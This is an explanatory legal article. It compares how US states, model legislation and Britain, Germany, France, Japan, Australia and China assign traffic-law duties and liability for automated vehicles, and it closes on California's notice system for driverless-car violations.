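| Texas | Owner of the ADS | "is considered the operator" | The same owner |
| California | Person in the driver's seat, or otherwise whoever engages the system | "causes the autonomous technology to engage" | That person, if anyone |
| Georgia | Whoever sets the vehicle going with the system engaged | "causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move or travel" | That person |
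| Colorado | Nobody named | Human-driver rules do "not apply to an automated driving system" | Not stated |
| Uniform Act | Registered automated driving provider | "automated driving provider" | The provider |

The Texas wording dates from January 2024, Alabama's from the end of its 2024 session, South Dakota's from a 2024 act and Colorado's from January 2025. Legislatures revise these laws often, sometimes by adding new duties elsewhere in the code. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

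### Statutes that name the system

Florida law used to treat the person who engaged the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator, even if that person was not in the car. Since 2019, the ADS itself has been the operator whenever it is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. Someone who sends an empty car to collect a child therefore no longer becomes its operator by engaging the system.

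Alabama attaches more conditions. The ADS must be engaged and "solely responsible for the driving task", and it must be operated and maintained as the vehicle's manufacturer intended. The vehicle also must not have issued a "request to intervene", a signal that a human should take over.

The condition about requests creates a difficulty for Level 3 cars. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 miles an hour towards the end of its operational design domain and issues a request for the woman in the driver's seat to take over. She needs a few seconds to put down her book, look at the road and take hold of the wheel. The ADS is still steering, but Alabama no longer deems it the operator once the request is made. If the car crosses a solid line two seconds later, the section does not identify an operator. A court would have to apply the ordinary meaning of "operator", and might find that the woman was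 the operator, although she had not yet touched the controls, or that there was no operator.

The maintenance condition has a sensible purpose, because an owner who ignores a faulty sensor should not be able to blame the software. But the section only removes the ADS as operator, without making the careless owner the operator instead. The parties may not discover the missed service until after a crash, so they could learn months later that the ADS was not the operator when it happened.

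Tennessee has a similar condition, that people operate the system reasonably and follow the manufacturer's instructions and warnings. It also makes the system the driver for more purposes, including the vehicle owner's liability for injuries, whereas most of these statutes mention only traffic and motor vehicle laws.

Some traffic rules require a driver to do something physical, such as signal by hand, which creates a problem like the one NHTSA met with the brake pedal. Michigan law deems an engaged ADS to satisfy "electronically" all physical acts that the law requires of a driver. A legislature can thus solve the problem for its own traffic code in one clause, while NHTSA has to address it standard by standard, but the state clause cannot change federal equipment rules.

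South Dakota uses nearly the same phrase, but its ADS "shall satisfy electronically" the physical acts. This could deem the acts satisfied, as Michigan's provision does, or it could require the system to carry out some electronic equivalent. The second reading would direct a command at software, which cannot be punished for failing to comply. The first reading makes more sense, though it fits the wording less well.

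Unlike Alabama and Florida, South Dakota also provides that when a vehicle breaks traffic law, the violation "must be imputed to the owner", whom the state may prosecute and convict. The ADS therefore counts as the driver when deciding whether the car broke a rule, but the owner is liable. This may work well for a taxi company that owns its fleet, but it is harder on someone who buys a car with an ADS for private use. The state can convict her if an update makes the car roll through a stop sign, even though she cannot inspect or rewrite the software.

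A 2026 bill in the New York State Legislature combines the two roles in the same way. It would allow cars with no human driver in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028. The ADS would count as the driver or operator, and the owner would be liable for the car's violations. The bill sets out how a municipality would post a notice to the owner, so its drafters evidently did not expect that naming the ADS as the driver would settle who should be held liable for a violation.

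### Statutes that name a person, or nobody

Texas makes the owner of the ADS the operator, rather than the ADS itself, "regardless of whether the person is physically present". The owner can be a company and can pay a fine, so the state has someone to pursue. But an ADS consists of hardware and software, which may have different owners. A car buyer presumably owns the car's cameras and computer, while the manufacturer may keep the rights to the software and license it to the buyer. The Texas section does not specify which of them owns the system. This problem does not arise for a robotaxi company that owns both the hardware and the software.

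Texas also treats the ADS as "licensed to operate the vehicle", although it has made the owner the operator. The division is odd but useful, because a company cannot pass a driving test and the provision prevents anyone from objecting that an unlicensed operator is on the road. South Dakota also deems the ADS licensed. Unlike an ordinary driving licence, a deemed licence requires no test, and neither section gives officials a way to suspend it. Texas can, however, withdraw the authorisation it introduced in 2025 for commercial driverless vehicles.

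Under a definition California adopted in 2012, the operator of an autonomous vehicle is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who engages the technology. Someone asleep behind the wheel is therefore the operator while the ADS drives. When a robotaxi arrives empty, the person who engages its system might be a technician at the depot that morning, the passenger who taps a button to start the ride, or the company, which can also be a "person" under the code. The definition is in California's provisions on autonomous vehicles, not its rules of the road, so it does not by itself determine who has broken a traffic rule.

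Georgia's rule is much the same, but it does not depend on who is in the seat, and it appears in the traffic code's general definition of an operator. Georgia also exempts the operator of a fully autonomous vehicle from needing a driving licence while the system is engaged. Vellinga's objection to treating a start button as one of the car's controls applies here too, although the exemption removes the licence requirement that was part of her worry.

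Colorado specifies which rules apply to an ADS instead of designating a driver. A rule that "by its nature regulates a human driver" does not apply to an ADS, unless it regulates the physical driving of the vehicle. The licence requirement therefore does not apply, but the speed limit does. The section does not directly identify who must obey the speed limit. However, it begins by allowing a person to "use an automated driving system to drive a motor vehicle", so one could argue that the user is driving and the ADS is her tool.

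Colorado also requires the system to be "capable of complying" with every state and federal law that applies to what it is doing. A system may meet this requirement even if it sometimes breaks the law, since a car that runs one red light may still be capable of stopping at red lights. Anyone who tests a system that lacks this capability needs approval from the state patrol and the transportation department. A tester without that approval commits a traffic infraction, and an officer may impound the car.

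### What the limiting phrases leave undecided

South Dakota's designation applies "for the purpose of assessing compliance" with traffic or motor vehicle laws, and Alabama and Michigan have similar wording. The phrase allows a court to compare what the car did with what the law requires of a driver. If the ADS is the driver and does not stop at a red light, there has been a violation. The phrase does not determine who should pay the fine, who owes compensation, or who has committed a crime that depends on knowledge or intent. South Dakota uses imputation to determine who pays the fine, but Alabama's section does not, so charging anyone there requires another rule.

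Texas adds the word "solely", so an injured cyclist cannot use the section to argue that the owner of the ADS counts as the operator in a claim for damages. She could still sue the owner on another basis, because the section does not grant immunity. South Dakota omits "solely", which gives a lawyer more room to argue that the stated purpose was only the legislature's main one. That argument is not very strong, because a legislature that names one purpose usually means to exclude others, but including "solely" removes most of the doubt.

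The Texas section leaves unclear which laws count as "traffic or motor vehicle laws". Suppose a man who owns both his car and its ADS gets drunk and lets the car take him home. Texas puts its drunk-driving offence in the penal code, not the transportation code. If the offence still counts as a motor vehicle law, the section makes him the operator while he is drunk in the back seat. If it does not, the section does not apply, and a court must decide whether he was operating the car in the ordinary sense. The wording therefore allows an argument for convicting him, though it would be strange to convict someone for letting the car drive instead of driving drunk.

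Alabama and Florida qualify their designations with "unless the context otherwise requires". Drafters often add this phrase so that courts can depart from a definition where applying it would produce nonsense. For example, a rule might require the operator to help anyone injured in a crash. An ADS might call an ambulance, but it cannot press on a wound, so a court could hold that "operator" in this rule must mean a human. The phrase would permit that decision, but the court would still have to decide whether the duty passes to a passenger, to the owner, or to nobody if the car is empty.

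Colorado has a similar exception for rules that regulate a human driver "by nature". Such a rule stops applying to the ADS in Colorado, while in Alabama it may still apply to someone the court has yet to identify. In either state, a judge may have to decide how each rule applies after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable for rules that rarely matter, but less satisfactory for the duty to help an injured person, because whoever is on the scene needs to know their legal obligations immediately.

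### A company that registers for the role

The Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act is meant to identify the responsible company before the car goes on the road. A company declares to the state's motor vehicle agency that it is an "automated driving provider." To qualify, it must have taken a substantial part in developing an ADS, have submitted a safety assessment of the system to NHTSA, or be registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer of vehicles or equipment. The company then designates the vehicles it will act for and is their legal driver during automated operation.

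The act enforces this through vehicle registration, which states already run. An automated vehicle cannot be registered without a provider, so a carmaker that wants to sell its vehicles has a reason to take on the role or find another company that will. For the privately owned Texas car, officials would not have to ask who owns the software, because the agency's records would show which company had accepted the role. The woman who bought the car would not become its driver by owning it or starting a trip.

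Under the act, the provider could be the software developer, the carmaker or a fleet company, as long as it meets one of the qualifications. This suits an industry in which several firms may contribute to one vehicle, but the company that the state can fine may not be the one that can correct the fault. Such a provider would need a contract that lets it demand changes from the developer. The act is a model statute, so it has no force until a state enacts it.

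## Which countries named a company or a human instead, and why?

Britain has enacted a scheme similar to the Uniform Law Commission's, in which a company accepts responsibility for automated vehicles before they go on the road. Germany, France and Japan have their own laws, Australia has a detailed plan, and China's legislature has begun considering a draft. None of these countries makes the ADS the driver. When no human is driving, they give the driver's duties to a company, a human or both.

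### Why Britain did not make the system the driver

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission worked on this question from 2018 to 2022. Their first consultation paper proposed that every automated driving system (ADS) should have a company behind it, called an "automated driving system entity", a term borrowed from Australia. The company would submit the system for approval, vouch for its safety and face sanctions if the system drove badly. An ADS is not a legal person, so if the law had made it the driver, the state would still have had no one to sanction.

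The Commissions also wanted a different kind of sanction. Penalty points may make a human driver more careful, and disqualification takes a driver off the road, but if an ADS misreads a junction, someone has to correct the software, because every car running it may make the same mistake. The Commissions therefore preferred to give a regulator a range of powers over the company, rather than have prosecutors pursue each offence as they would with a human driver. They also did not want to hold the person in the driving seat responsible for the system's driving, partly because people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely goes wrong.

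The UK Parliament adopted many of their recommendations in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, as the government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* acknowledges. The Act became law on 20 May 2024.

### The company behind the car

The Act lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in at least some places and circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs constant supervision therefore cannot qualify.

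Every authorised vehicle must at all times have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test for authorisation. The entity must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job. The carmaker or another company, such as a software developer, could take the role. A public register lists the company, so nobody has to work out who owns the software, as they might have to in Texas.

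Under the Act, some self-driving features don't need someone in the car who can take control. A journey without such a person also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. If a robotaxi stops on a level crossing, the operator has to notice and get it moved, while the self-driving entity has to deal with whatever made the software stop there. One company could hold both roles.

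The Act still needs a way to decide whether a car with no driver has broken a rule written for drivers, so it compares the car with an imaginary human driver. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" when it does something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, if an individual had been in control. Officials must assume that nothing can be proved about this imaginary individual's state of mind. Speeding therefore counts, because a human can commit that offence without meaning to, but an offence that requires intent does not. Treating the ADS as the driver serves much the same purpose in South Dakota, but the British Act gives the software no legal role.

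When a vehicle commits an infraction, the transport secretary can send the self-driving entity three kinds of notice. A compliance notice requires it to take steps to prevent similar infractions, a redress notice requires it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users, and a monetary penalty notice requires it to pay the state. If a fleet keeps blocking a junction used by buses, for example, the company might have to change its software by a certain date and compensate the bus operator. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after a single infraction, but does not have to. None of the three notices can be sent if the infraction was entirely the result of a licensed operator breaching its own requirements.

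The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without trying to establish blame or liability. This suits the Commissions' aim of learning from mistakes, because engineers may speak more freely to inspectors who are not deciding whether to penalise their employer.

### The person in the driving seat

Under the Act, a human is sometimes the driver, but the software never is. The "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised feature is on. She counts as the driver under all other legislation, but does not commit an offence arising from how the car is driven.

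A woman reading a novel while her car drives itself along a motorway is therefore not guilty of speeding if the car speeds. But she is still guilty of an offence if she is drunk, because her immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. This limit makes sense because she may have to take over, and it leaves someone responsible for the many minor duties the law gives drivers, except those that concern the driving itself.

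In Britain, when the car asks the user-in-charge to take over, her immunity continues until the end of a transition period, which must be long enough for her to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period. After it ends, she is still immune for anything that happens because the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response. Alabama's designation, by contrast, ends as soon as the system makes the request.

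The user-in-charge can also be liable for an unpaid toll, and for where the car is parked if she chooses to leave it there. She loses her immunity if she deliberately interferes with the equipment to make the feature work where it isn't authorised. If prosecutors charge her with speeding, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time, and her proof will presumably depend on the car's records.

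A passenger in the back of a robotaxi is not a user-in-charge and does not have a driver's duties. But anyone who uses a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, or causes or permits someone else to do so, commits an offence unless an authorised feature is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. Someone whose car can drive itself on motorways could go to prison for up to two years for sending it across town empty, and for life if it kills someone. A passenger who reasonably believed that a taxi had the necessary permission has a defence.

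### Crimes of information

The Act's main offences for self-driving entities and licensed operators concern what they tell the regulator rather than how the car drives. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. An individual convicted of this offence faces up to five years in prison.

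Suppose a developer's tests show that its system often misses cyclists at dusk, and the developer leaves these results out of its application. A car using the system later kills a cyclist at dusk. The maximum sentence rises to 14 years, because the missing results would have revealed a heightened risk of this kind of incident. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company told the government, but not that the software was careless or knew anything. The company could defend itself by proving that it had taken all reasonable precautions.

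A company cannot go to prison, so the Act also makes individuals within it criminally liable. Regulations may require the company to nominate an individual responsible for its information, and that person commits the offence along with the company unless he proves that he took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is also guilty. Investigators can require a company to do what it reasonably can to produce its employees for interview. This includes employees abroad with no other connection to the United Kingdom, who may well know more about the fault than anyone in the country.

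These offences place criminal guilt on people who can know facts and make decisions. They are less useful against a company that honestly reports an unsafe system. If the government authorises the system anyway and it hurts someone, the company has committed no information offence, so the state has to rely on its regulatory powers or other criminal law.

### A statute that is mostly waiting

Hardly any of this applied in practice by late 2026. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* (Wright, Argo and Machin, 2025) reports that only the general provisions in the last part of the Act were in force in August 2025. The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The government opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June 2026 and planned to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to transport minister Lightwood's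 *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (Beyond the Vote, 2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. Until then, Britain has no authorised self-driving entities and no users-in-charge to whom the immunity could apply.

A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services has moved faster. The government laid the regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026 (Lightwood, 2026, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). In London, the national government grants the permits, but the city's transport authority must consent (London Assembly, 2026, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*). Nobody had used the scheme by early September. Uber's cars with software from the British company Wayve were then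 operating under ordinary private hire licences, which require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The cars still had human drivers on 1 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap*).

### Germany kept a human in the law

In *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving*, Böning and Canny (2021) describe a "driver-centred principle" that goes back to Carl Benz's first car. Germany's first law on automated driving, which took effect in June 2017, followed this principle. Under Section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, the person who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the vehicle counts as the driver, even though she is not steering. She may turn her attention away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay. She must take over when the system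 prompts her to, or when she should realise from obvious circumstances that she can no longer use the function as intended.

The rule's advantage is that police and courts always have a human driver to deal with. It also avoided any conflict with the Vienna Convention's requirement that every vehicle have a driver, which mattered because Article 34bis was still five years away. Vellinga's objection to treating users as drivers applies here, because the woman counts as the driver even during manoeuvres she did not choose. In practice the rule may be milder than it sounds, because German traffic offences generally require intent or negligence, and it is hard to call her negligent for looking away when the statute allows it. If the car speeds while she is lawfully reading, there may be nobody to fine, even though she is legally the driver.

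This approach cannot work for a vehicle with nobody in it. In July 2021 Germany therefore added rules for vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas, and divided the driver's duties among three parties. The keeper, usually the person or company running the vehicle, must maintain it and make sure that someone supervises it. The manufacturer must show that the vehicle's electronics are secure against attack, assess the risks, and declare that the vehicle meets the legal requirements, including the ability to obey traffic rules by itself. A "technical supervisor", who must be a human, can switch the system off and approve manoeuvres from a distance.

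Suppose a lorry is blocking a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid line, which the traffic rules forbid. The system must stop the shuttle safely, suggest a way round and send the supervisor the information she needs to judge that route. She then decides whether the shuttle may proceed. She does not steer the shuttle or have to watch the whole trip.

Germany gives the keeper, the manufacturer and the supervisor duties that each can perform, which is better than making a passenger responsible for software. The supervisor's role is the weak point. She may have to decide quickly whether to allow a manoeuvre, using data the system has selected, and if the manoeuvre ends in a crash, her decision is the human one closest to it. The keeper and manufacturer could both argue that she should have refused. However, requiring a human supervisor let Germany point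 to someone who could stop the vehicle, at a time when the Vienna treaty still had no exception for driverless vehicles.

### France and Japan

France adopted its rules in an ordinance of 14 April 2021 and a decree that June, and they took effect in September 2022. A driver in France is normally criminally responsible for offences committed while driving, but Article L123-1 of the highway code lifts that responsibility for manoeuvres made while an ADS controls the vehicle within its conditions of use. The driver must remain able to respond to a request to take over. She becomes responsible again when she takes control, or when the transition period ends if she has not. Even while the ADS is driving, she remains responsible for obeying police instructions and giving way to emergency vehicles.

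This is close to the British immunity, but France exposes the manufacturer to ordinary criminal law. Under Article L123-2, the manufacturer can be guilty of unintentionally killing or injuring someone if the ADS was in control and the manufacturer was at fault. The prosecutor must therefore show that the company was careless, perhaps in its testing or in its response to an earlier incident. The article covers deaths and injuries, so a speeding fine would need another legal basis.

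Japan avoided the problem of identifying a driver by excluding driverless operation from the legal definition of "driving". Its amended Road Traffic Act, in force since 1 April 2023, creates a category called "specified automated operation" for vehicles that travel without anyone ready to drive them. The rules for drivers do not apply to this activity directly, but anyone who wants to carry it out needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police.

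The permit holder submits a plan for the service, which must carry people or goods in a way that benefits local residents. It must also appoint a supervisor, who rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. After a crash, the supervisor has duties a driver would normally have, such as alerting the emergency services, and the permit holder must be able to send someone to the scene. The commission can suspend or cancel the permit. The town of Eiheiji began the first such service in May 2023, with small vehicles on a former railway line.

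Japan's statute fits one of the readings of the Geneva treaty that Smith describes, under which the driver rules do not apply to automated driving. The permit system suits a village shuttle or a delivery company. It works much less well for someone who wants their own car to pick them up from the station, because they would need a plan and a supervisor for the trip.

### Australia and China: the company behind the system

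Australia's transport ministers agreed in 2018 that a company should be responsible for an ADS while it is driving. The National Transport Commission, which develops transport law for Australia's governments, called this company the automated driving system entity, the term the British Commissions borrowed. Ministers agreed on a national framework in 2022, and the federal government consulted on the details in 2024.

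Under the plan, the entity would certify that its system was safe before it went on the market, and then owe a general duty to keep it safe for as long as anyone used it. The entity would need a corporate presence in Australia and enough money to meet its obligations. Its executives would have their own duty to see that it complied. A national regulator would supervise the entity, while states and territories would continue to deal with human drivers and the people who have to take over from the system.

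Under the general duty, the regulator could act against a company that neglected a known fault, even if no car had yet broken a rule or hit anyone. The duty would also cover faults that nobody thought to mention in detailed regulations. A company might reasonably object that it cannot tell in advance how much safety is enough, which is a common complaint about general duties in workplace safety law.

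A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which had its first reading in August 2026, has a separate chapter on automated vehicles. A 2021 draft had only a new provision on testing them and bringing them to market, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the public could comment on the new draft until 26 September.

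Article 97 makes the manufacturer or importer responsible for dealing with a traffic violation that occurs while a vehicle's automated driving function is on. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to that function has to prove it. Including the importer gives Chinese police a company they can reach when the manufacturer is abroad. The rule does not apply to driver assistance, so it changes nothing for most drivers. Level 2 driver-assistance systems had a penetration rate of 70.5 per cent among passenger vehicles in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

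It is unclear what dealing with a violation would involve. In Newly Possible's unofficial English translation, *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, the company "shall handle the matter", and a later article leaves the details to the police ministry and other departments. The draft's general fine for minor violations is 50 to 200 yuan, but that provision covers drivers, owners and managers of vehicles and does not mention manufacturers. Even if it applied to them, a fine that small would hardly affect a carmaker unless it were imposed thousands of times.

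The chapter's other powers should matter more to the company. A vehicle must pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before the manufacturer may produce it for sale or the importer may bring it in. If the authorities later decide that a system is dangerous on the road, they can order the company to suspend its use and recall the vehicles. The company must also prevent the function from starting outside its operational design domain, and must not exaggerate in advertising what the function can do.

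Article 97 of China's draft traffic law covers only violations, although Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, describes the change as covering crashes too. For crashes, according to Newly Possible's translation, the draft requires compulsory insurance for automated vehicles and keeps the ordinary compensation rules, under which manufacturers are liable for defective products. A finding that the carmaker must deal with a red-light violation might help an injured cyclist show that the car was defective, but Article 97 does not determine whether her claim succeeds.

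### Who has the duty, and when

| Regime | Who takes on the duties | What triggers this | Whom the state can sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, someone able to take control | Self-driving entity for the driving, user-in-charge for the driver's other duties | An authorised feature is on | The entity, and the user for her own duties |
| Britain, nobody able to take control | Self-driving entity for the driving, licensed operator for oversight | A journey without a user-in-charge | Both companies |
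| Germany, 2017 rules | The human who activates the system | Activation and use | That human, if at fault |
| Germany, 2021 rules | Keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor | Driverless operation in an approved area | Each for its own duties |
| France | The driver for taking over, the manufacturer for deaths and injuries | The ADS has control within its conditions of use | The driver after a failed takeover, the manufacturer if at fault |
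| Japan | Permit holder and its supervisor | Operation without anyone ready to drive | The permit holder and supervisor |
| Australia, planned | The system entity | The ADS is on the market or in use | The entity and its executives |
| China, draft | Manufacturer or importer | The automated function is on | The manufacturer or importer |

Most of these rules depend on whether the system was on at a particular moment. The evidence will usually be in the car's records, which may be controlled by a company with an interest in showing that a human was driving. Germany requires the car to store data on when the function was on or off (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*). China's draft lets the police retrieve data after a crash and requires manufacturers to supply it for investigations of violations. In Britain, the Act requires each authorisation to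 specify how a feature is turned on and off, so that a company cannot redefine "on" after a crash.

The choice of company also reflects the kind of vehicle legislators had in mind. Japan regulates the organisation running a local service, which can send someone to a stranded shuttle. China regulates the manufacturer, which makes more sense for privately owned cars because their owners cannot inspect or correct the software. Britain and Germany involve both because a vehicle with nobody in it needs someone to respond when a problem occurs and someone to correct the design.

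### The case against naming a company

Giving the duties to a company favours large companies. Britain requires the self-driving entity to have good financial standing, and Australia plans something similar. A start-up with excellent software but little money might have to persuade a carmaker to take on the role, and the carmaker could demand a share of the business or prefer its own system. If only a few large firms can qualify, buyers may also have fewer systems to choose from and pay more for them.

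The financial requirement does serve a purpose, though, because a company that cannot afford to correct a fault or pay a penalty leaves the losses from its mistakes to people who never agreed to invest in it. Regulators could reduce the burden by letting small firms use insurance or a bond in place of large reserves, and by limiting early authorisations to a few vehicles. The Act would allow some of this, since it lets the government authorise individual vehicles and tie the maximum penalty to a company's turnover.

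Companies also fail or abandon projects. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, in 2022, after investing billions of dollars in it. A car can easily last 15 years, and its ADS needs updates as roads, rules and security threats change. If the responsible company disappears, there may be nobody able to supply those updates. This could affect every car that uses the company's system, whereas a human driver who dies or moves abroad affects only one.

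Britain has partly prepared for this. A schedule to the Act contains a backstop procedure for changing or withdrawing an authorisation when the self-driving entity is defunct. A company that gives up the role remains answerable for what happened while it held it, so it cannot escape a penalty by resigning. Someone who could not reasonably have known that the authorisation had ended keeps her immunity as a user-in-charge. But these rules don't keep the self-driving system running. Without it, a car with a steering wheel becomes an ordinary car, and a car with no controls may be unusable. A penalty against a bankrupt company isn't worth much either. Lawmakers could require companies to set aside money for continued support, or to deposit their software with someone who could maintain it, but that would again raise the cost of entry for small firms.

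Vehicles also change after the company sells them. An owner may install unofficial software to make her car drive faster, or a garage may replace a windscreen and leave a camera slightly out of line. The company did not make these changes and may not know about them.

Both Britain and China penalise deliberate tampering. The Act extends existing offences to cover interfering with a vehicle's driving software and installing unsuitable software. Under Article 157 of the Chinese draft, the police can order anyone who alters an automated driving function without permission to restore the vehicle, and can have the vehicle scrapped if it cannot be restored. The fine is 20,000 to 50,000 yuan if the offender made little or no money from the alteration, and up to ten times the illegal income otherwise.

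However, neither law fully protects the company. In China, the manufacturer can avoid responsibility by proving that a violation was unrelated to the automated driving function. If the owner's unofficial software made the car speed, the violation did involve that function, so on a literal reading the manufacturer is still responsible. In Britain, the government can penalise a self-driving entity for an infraction without showing that the entity was at fault, and the only stated exception is for failures by a licensed operator. A sensible official would not penalise the company for a garage's mistake, but the company has to rely on that discretion. It could protect itself by designing the car to check its own cameras and not drive if one is misaligned. It could also bar independent garages from working on the car, which would reduce its risk of penalties but make repairs more expensive.

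## Who gets the ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule?

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw an empty Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. The car pulled over and, KTNV reported, connected the officers to a Waymo employee through its communication system. The officers did not write a ticket because their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", as their department put it online. They told Waymo about the "glitch" and hoped that reprogramming would prevent more illegal turns, according to Carrier Management (2025).

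The turn hurt nobody, so nobody could sue Waymo for damages. Violations like this one are by far the most common kind, and a ticket is usually the only legal response to them.

Police in San Bruno couldn't ticket a driverless Waymo for an illegal U-turn because California law required officers to cite only human drivers for moving violations, according to a San Bruno sergeant, Scott Smithmatungol, quoted in Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn*. A moving violation is an offence committed through the driving itself, such as speeding or an illegal turn. Jalopnik thinks the rule is generally good because it sends the ticket to the person who committed the violation rather than to an owner who was somewhere else. That makes sense when someone lends her car to a friend, but when the car is empty, the rule leaves nobody to cite.

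California's definition of an autonomous vehicle's operator did not help the officers because it is not part of the rules of the road. They also could not cite the employee on the line, because the employee had not been driving.

### The same U-turn under four laws

If the same car made the same turn in a state where the law, like the Alabama section, makes the ADS the operator but doesn't specify who gets the ticket, the officer could conclude that the operator broke a traffic rule. But unless another rule specified whom to ticket, the officer could only call the company, as the San Bruno police did.

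South Dakota also makes the automated driving system the operator, but attributes the violation to the vehicle's owner. If Waymo owns the car, Waymo gets the ticket, pays it and learns about the fault. If Waymo leases the car from a finance company, the state can convict the finance company, which can't change the software and can only pass the ticket on to Waymo.

Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) as the operator. For a robotaxi, that owner is very likely the company that runs the service, even if another firm owns the rest of the car. Texas therefore comes closest to sending both the fine and the information about the violation to the firm that can correct the software, although the ticket may not get past the department that pays it.

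Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. For a Jaguar operated by Waymo, the notice goes to Waymo, not Jaguar, because the rules refer to the manufacturer of the autonomous technology. The notice carries no fine, but Waymo must forward it to the agency that issues its permits.

| Kind of law | Who receives the paper | Who pays | Does it reach whoever can change the software? |
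|---|---|---|---|
| ADS is the operator, with nothing more (Alabama) | Nobody in particular | Nobody, unless another rule applies | Only if the police contact the company |
| ADS is the operator, owner of the vehicle liable (South Dakota) | Owner of the vehicle | The same owner | Yes, if the software company owns the car |
| Owner of the ADS is the operator (Texas) | Owner of the ADS | The same owner | Usually, for a robotaxi |
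| Notice to the manufacturer (California) | Manufacturer of the technology, then the regulator | Nobody | Yes |

### How California's notice works

In 2024, a year before the San Bruno stop, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777, which created the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The provision could not take effect until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had written regulations for it. The department adopted them in April 2026, and police could use the notice from 1 July.

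Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* allows an officer who sees an alleged violation while the autonomous technology is engaged to issue a notice. The notice must identify the violation, date, time, place and licence plate. It does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the manufacturer can dispute what happened.

Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, the San Bruno officers could now tell the remote employee that a notice was coming and leave it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. They could also hand it to a Waymo representative who came to the scene. If they had seen the turn but not stopped the car, they could send the notice to an address that the company must provide. Waymo would then have 72 hours to submit the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer had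 marked it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

Under the statute, the 72 hours run from when the officer issues the notice, though the DMV may choose another period. Under the DMV's memo, they run from when the manufacturer receives it. If an officer leaves a notice in an empty car on Friday night and staff don't find it until Monday, it is unclear which day the company received it. If it is a priority notice, the car could carry passengers all weekend with the warning still inside.

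A bigger weakness is that the DMV depends on the company to pass on complaints about itself. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June hearing, points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and that it is not clear how police could check whether the company did. A company that fails to submit a notice in time could lose its permit or have it restricted, but only if someone notices the omission. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy would solve most of the problem with little extra work.

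Getting the paper forms can also be an obstacle. According to the California DMV's *Law Enforcement Resources* page, police agencies must order them on their own letterhead by mail, fax or email, and the DMV fills the order if it has forms in stock. An officer without a form is in much the same position as the officers in San Bruno.

Once the DMV has a notice, it can ask for evidence that a traffic court would rarely see, including video from the start of the stop, the car's speed and acceleration, and the steering and braking commands. For the U-turn, this data might show whether the car failed to detect a sign or had the wrong rule in its map. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV said it will investigate and decide "what remediation, if any, is required". If the manufacturer cannot correct the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

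Nothing requires the DMV to go that far. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reported that critics complained AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice. The bill's author, Phil Ting, argued that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits when necessary. Both the critics and Ting are right, because the notice is a way of reporting violations to a regulator. The DMV's April press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), described the notice as enabling police "to cite AV companies", which makes it sound more like a ticket than it is.

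### Counting the violations

California has apparently not published a count of the notices issued since July. DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, reported that driverless cars were increasingly "racking up tickets", but the trend is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars drove and how many police were watching. In Texas and Georgia, where a person or company can be the operator, an officer may be able to use an ordinary ticket. Officials there would then have to separate robotaxi tickets from everyone else's before counting them.

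Crash figures are much easier to find, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. The California State Assembly's briefing counts 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021. These figures are a poor substitute for ticket counts because they leave out illegal U-turns that don't cause a crash and include crashes where another driver runs into a robotaxi at a red light.

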